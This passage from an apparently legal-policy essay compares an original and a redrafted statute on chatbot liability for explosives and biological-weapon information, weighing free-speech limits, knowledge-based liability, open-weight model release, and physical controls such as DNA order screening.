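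Under the original statute, a cautious company would refuse to explain to the chemistry student why some compounds are unstable. The redrafted statute does not cover her question. Clauses 2 to 4 concern only biological weapons, and she has no violent plan that would trigger clause 5.

The redrafted statute also lets the chatbot help the novelist with her explosives research again, unless the company's own policy forbids it. If her next book is about a biological attack, the chatbot can write the plot and the characters' fear but must withhold details that would meaningfully assist a real attack. She could argue in court that realism requires those details. This restriction is the statute's clearest burden on lawful speech, and the state would have to justify it under strict scrutiny by showing that the withheld details would materially help an attacker.

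Under the original statute, the anonymous user receives no explosives instructions. The new statute lets the company answer or refuse, because the state has not shown that a chatbot adds much to decades of published manuals. This protects the public less if he is a bomber. If he asks for detailed help with a biological weapon, the company must take reasonable measures to withhold it, even though he has said nothing about his motives.

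Both versions treat the user who has announced an attack the same way, but they differ on when the company is liable. The original penalises the company for any answer he obtains, even if it had excellent filters and did not know about him. The redrafted version penalises it for an answer about making explosives only if it knew of his plan. If no employee read the message and the company did not deliberately avoid learning of it, the state cannot recover a penalty. A victim might still sue for negligence, but would face the difficulties that *Joshi* presents.

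### What the redrafted statute misses

Open-weight models are the largest gap, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. If tests showed that a model gave meaningful assistance and no safeguard could survive its release, clause 3 would in effect forbid the developer from publishing it. The clause doesn't require developers to get approval before publishing, but a court might treat that result much like a prior restraint.

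Mark and Scher defend limits on open release by comparing it to material support for terrorism. They reason that a dangerous model would save attackers resources, just as training or money would. The comparison is weak for a model published to everyone, because the ban in *Holder* did not cover independent speech. A better argument would rest on the scale of the possible harm and proof that the particular model offers something that available models do not.

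A legislature could narrow clause 3 for these models by requiring developers to test them before publication and to remove dangerous knowledge during training where they reasonably can. This would delay a release without giving officials a veto. The requirement would reduce the danger only if the knowledge stayed removed after users altered the model, and it would need separate supporting evidence.

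The statute also does not cover attackers who seek instructions for conventional explosives without revealing their plans, because a rule that covered them would also keep students and novelists from getting answers.

Physical controls cover some of these gaps because they apply whether someone got the instructions from a hosted chatbot, a downloaded model or a library book. Alongside the statute, the legislature could require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, and the state could keep enforcing permits for commercial explosives. The state's best reason for also keeping clause 3 is that DNA screening has gaps.
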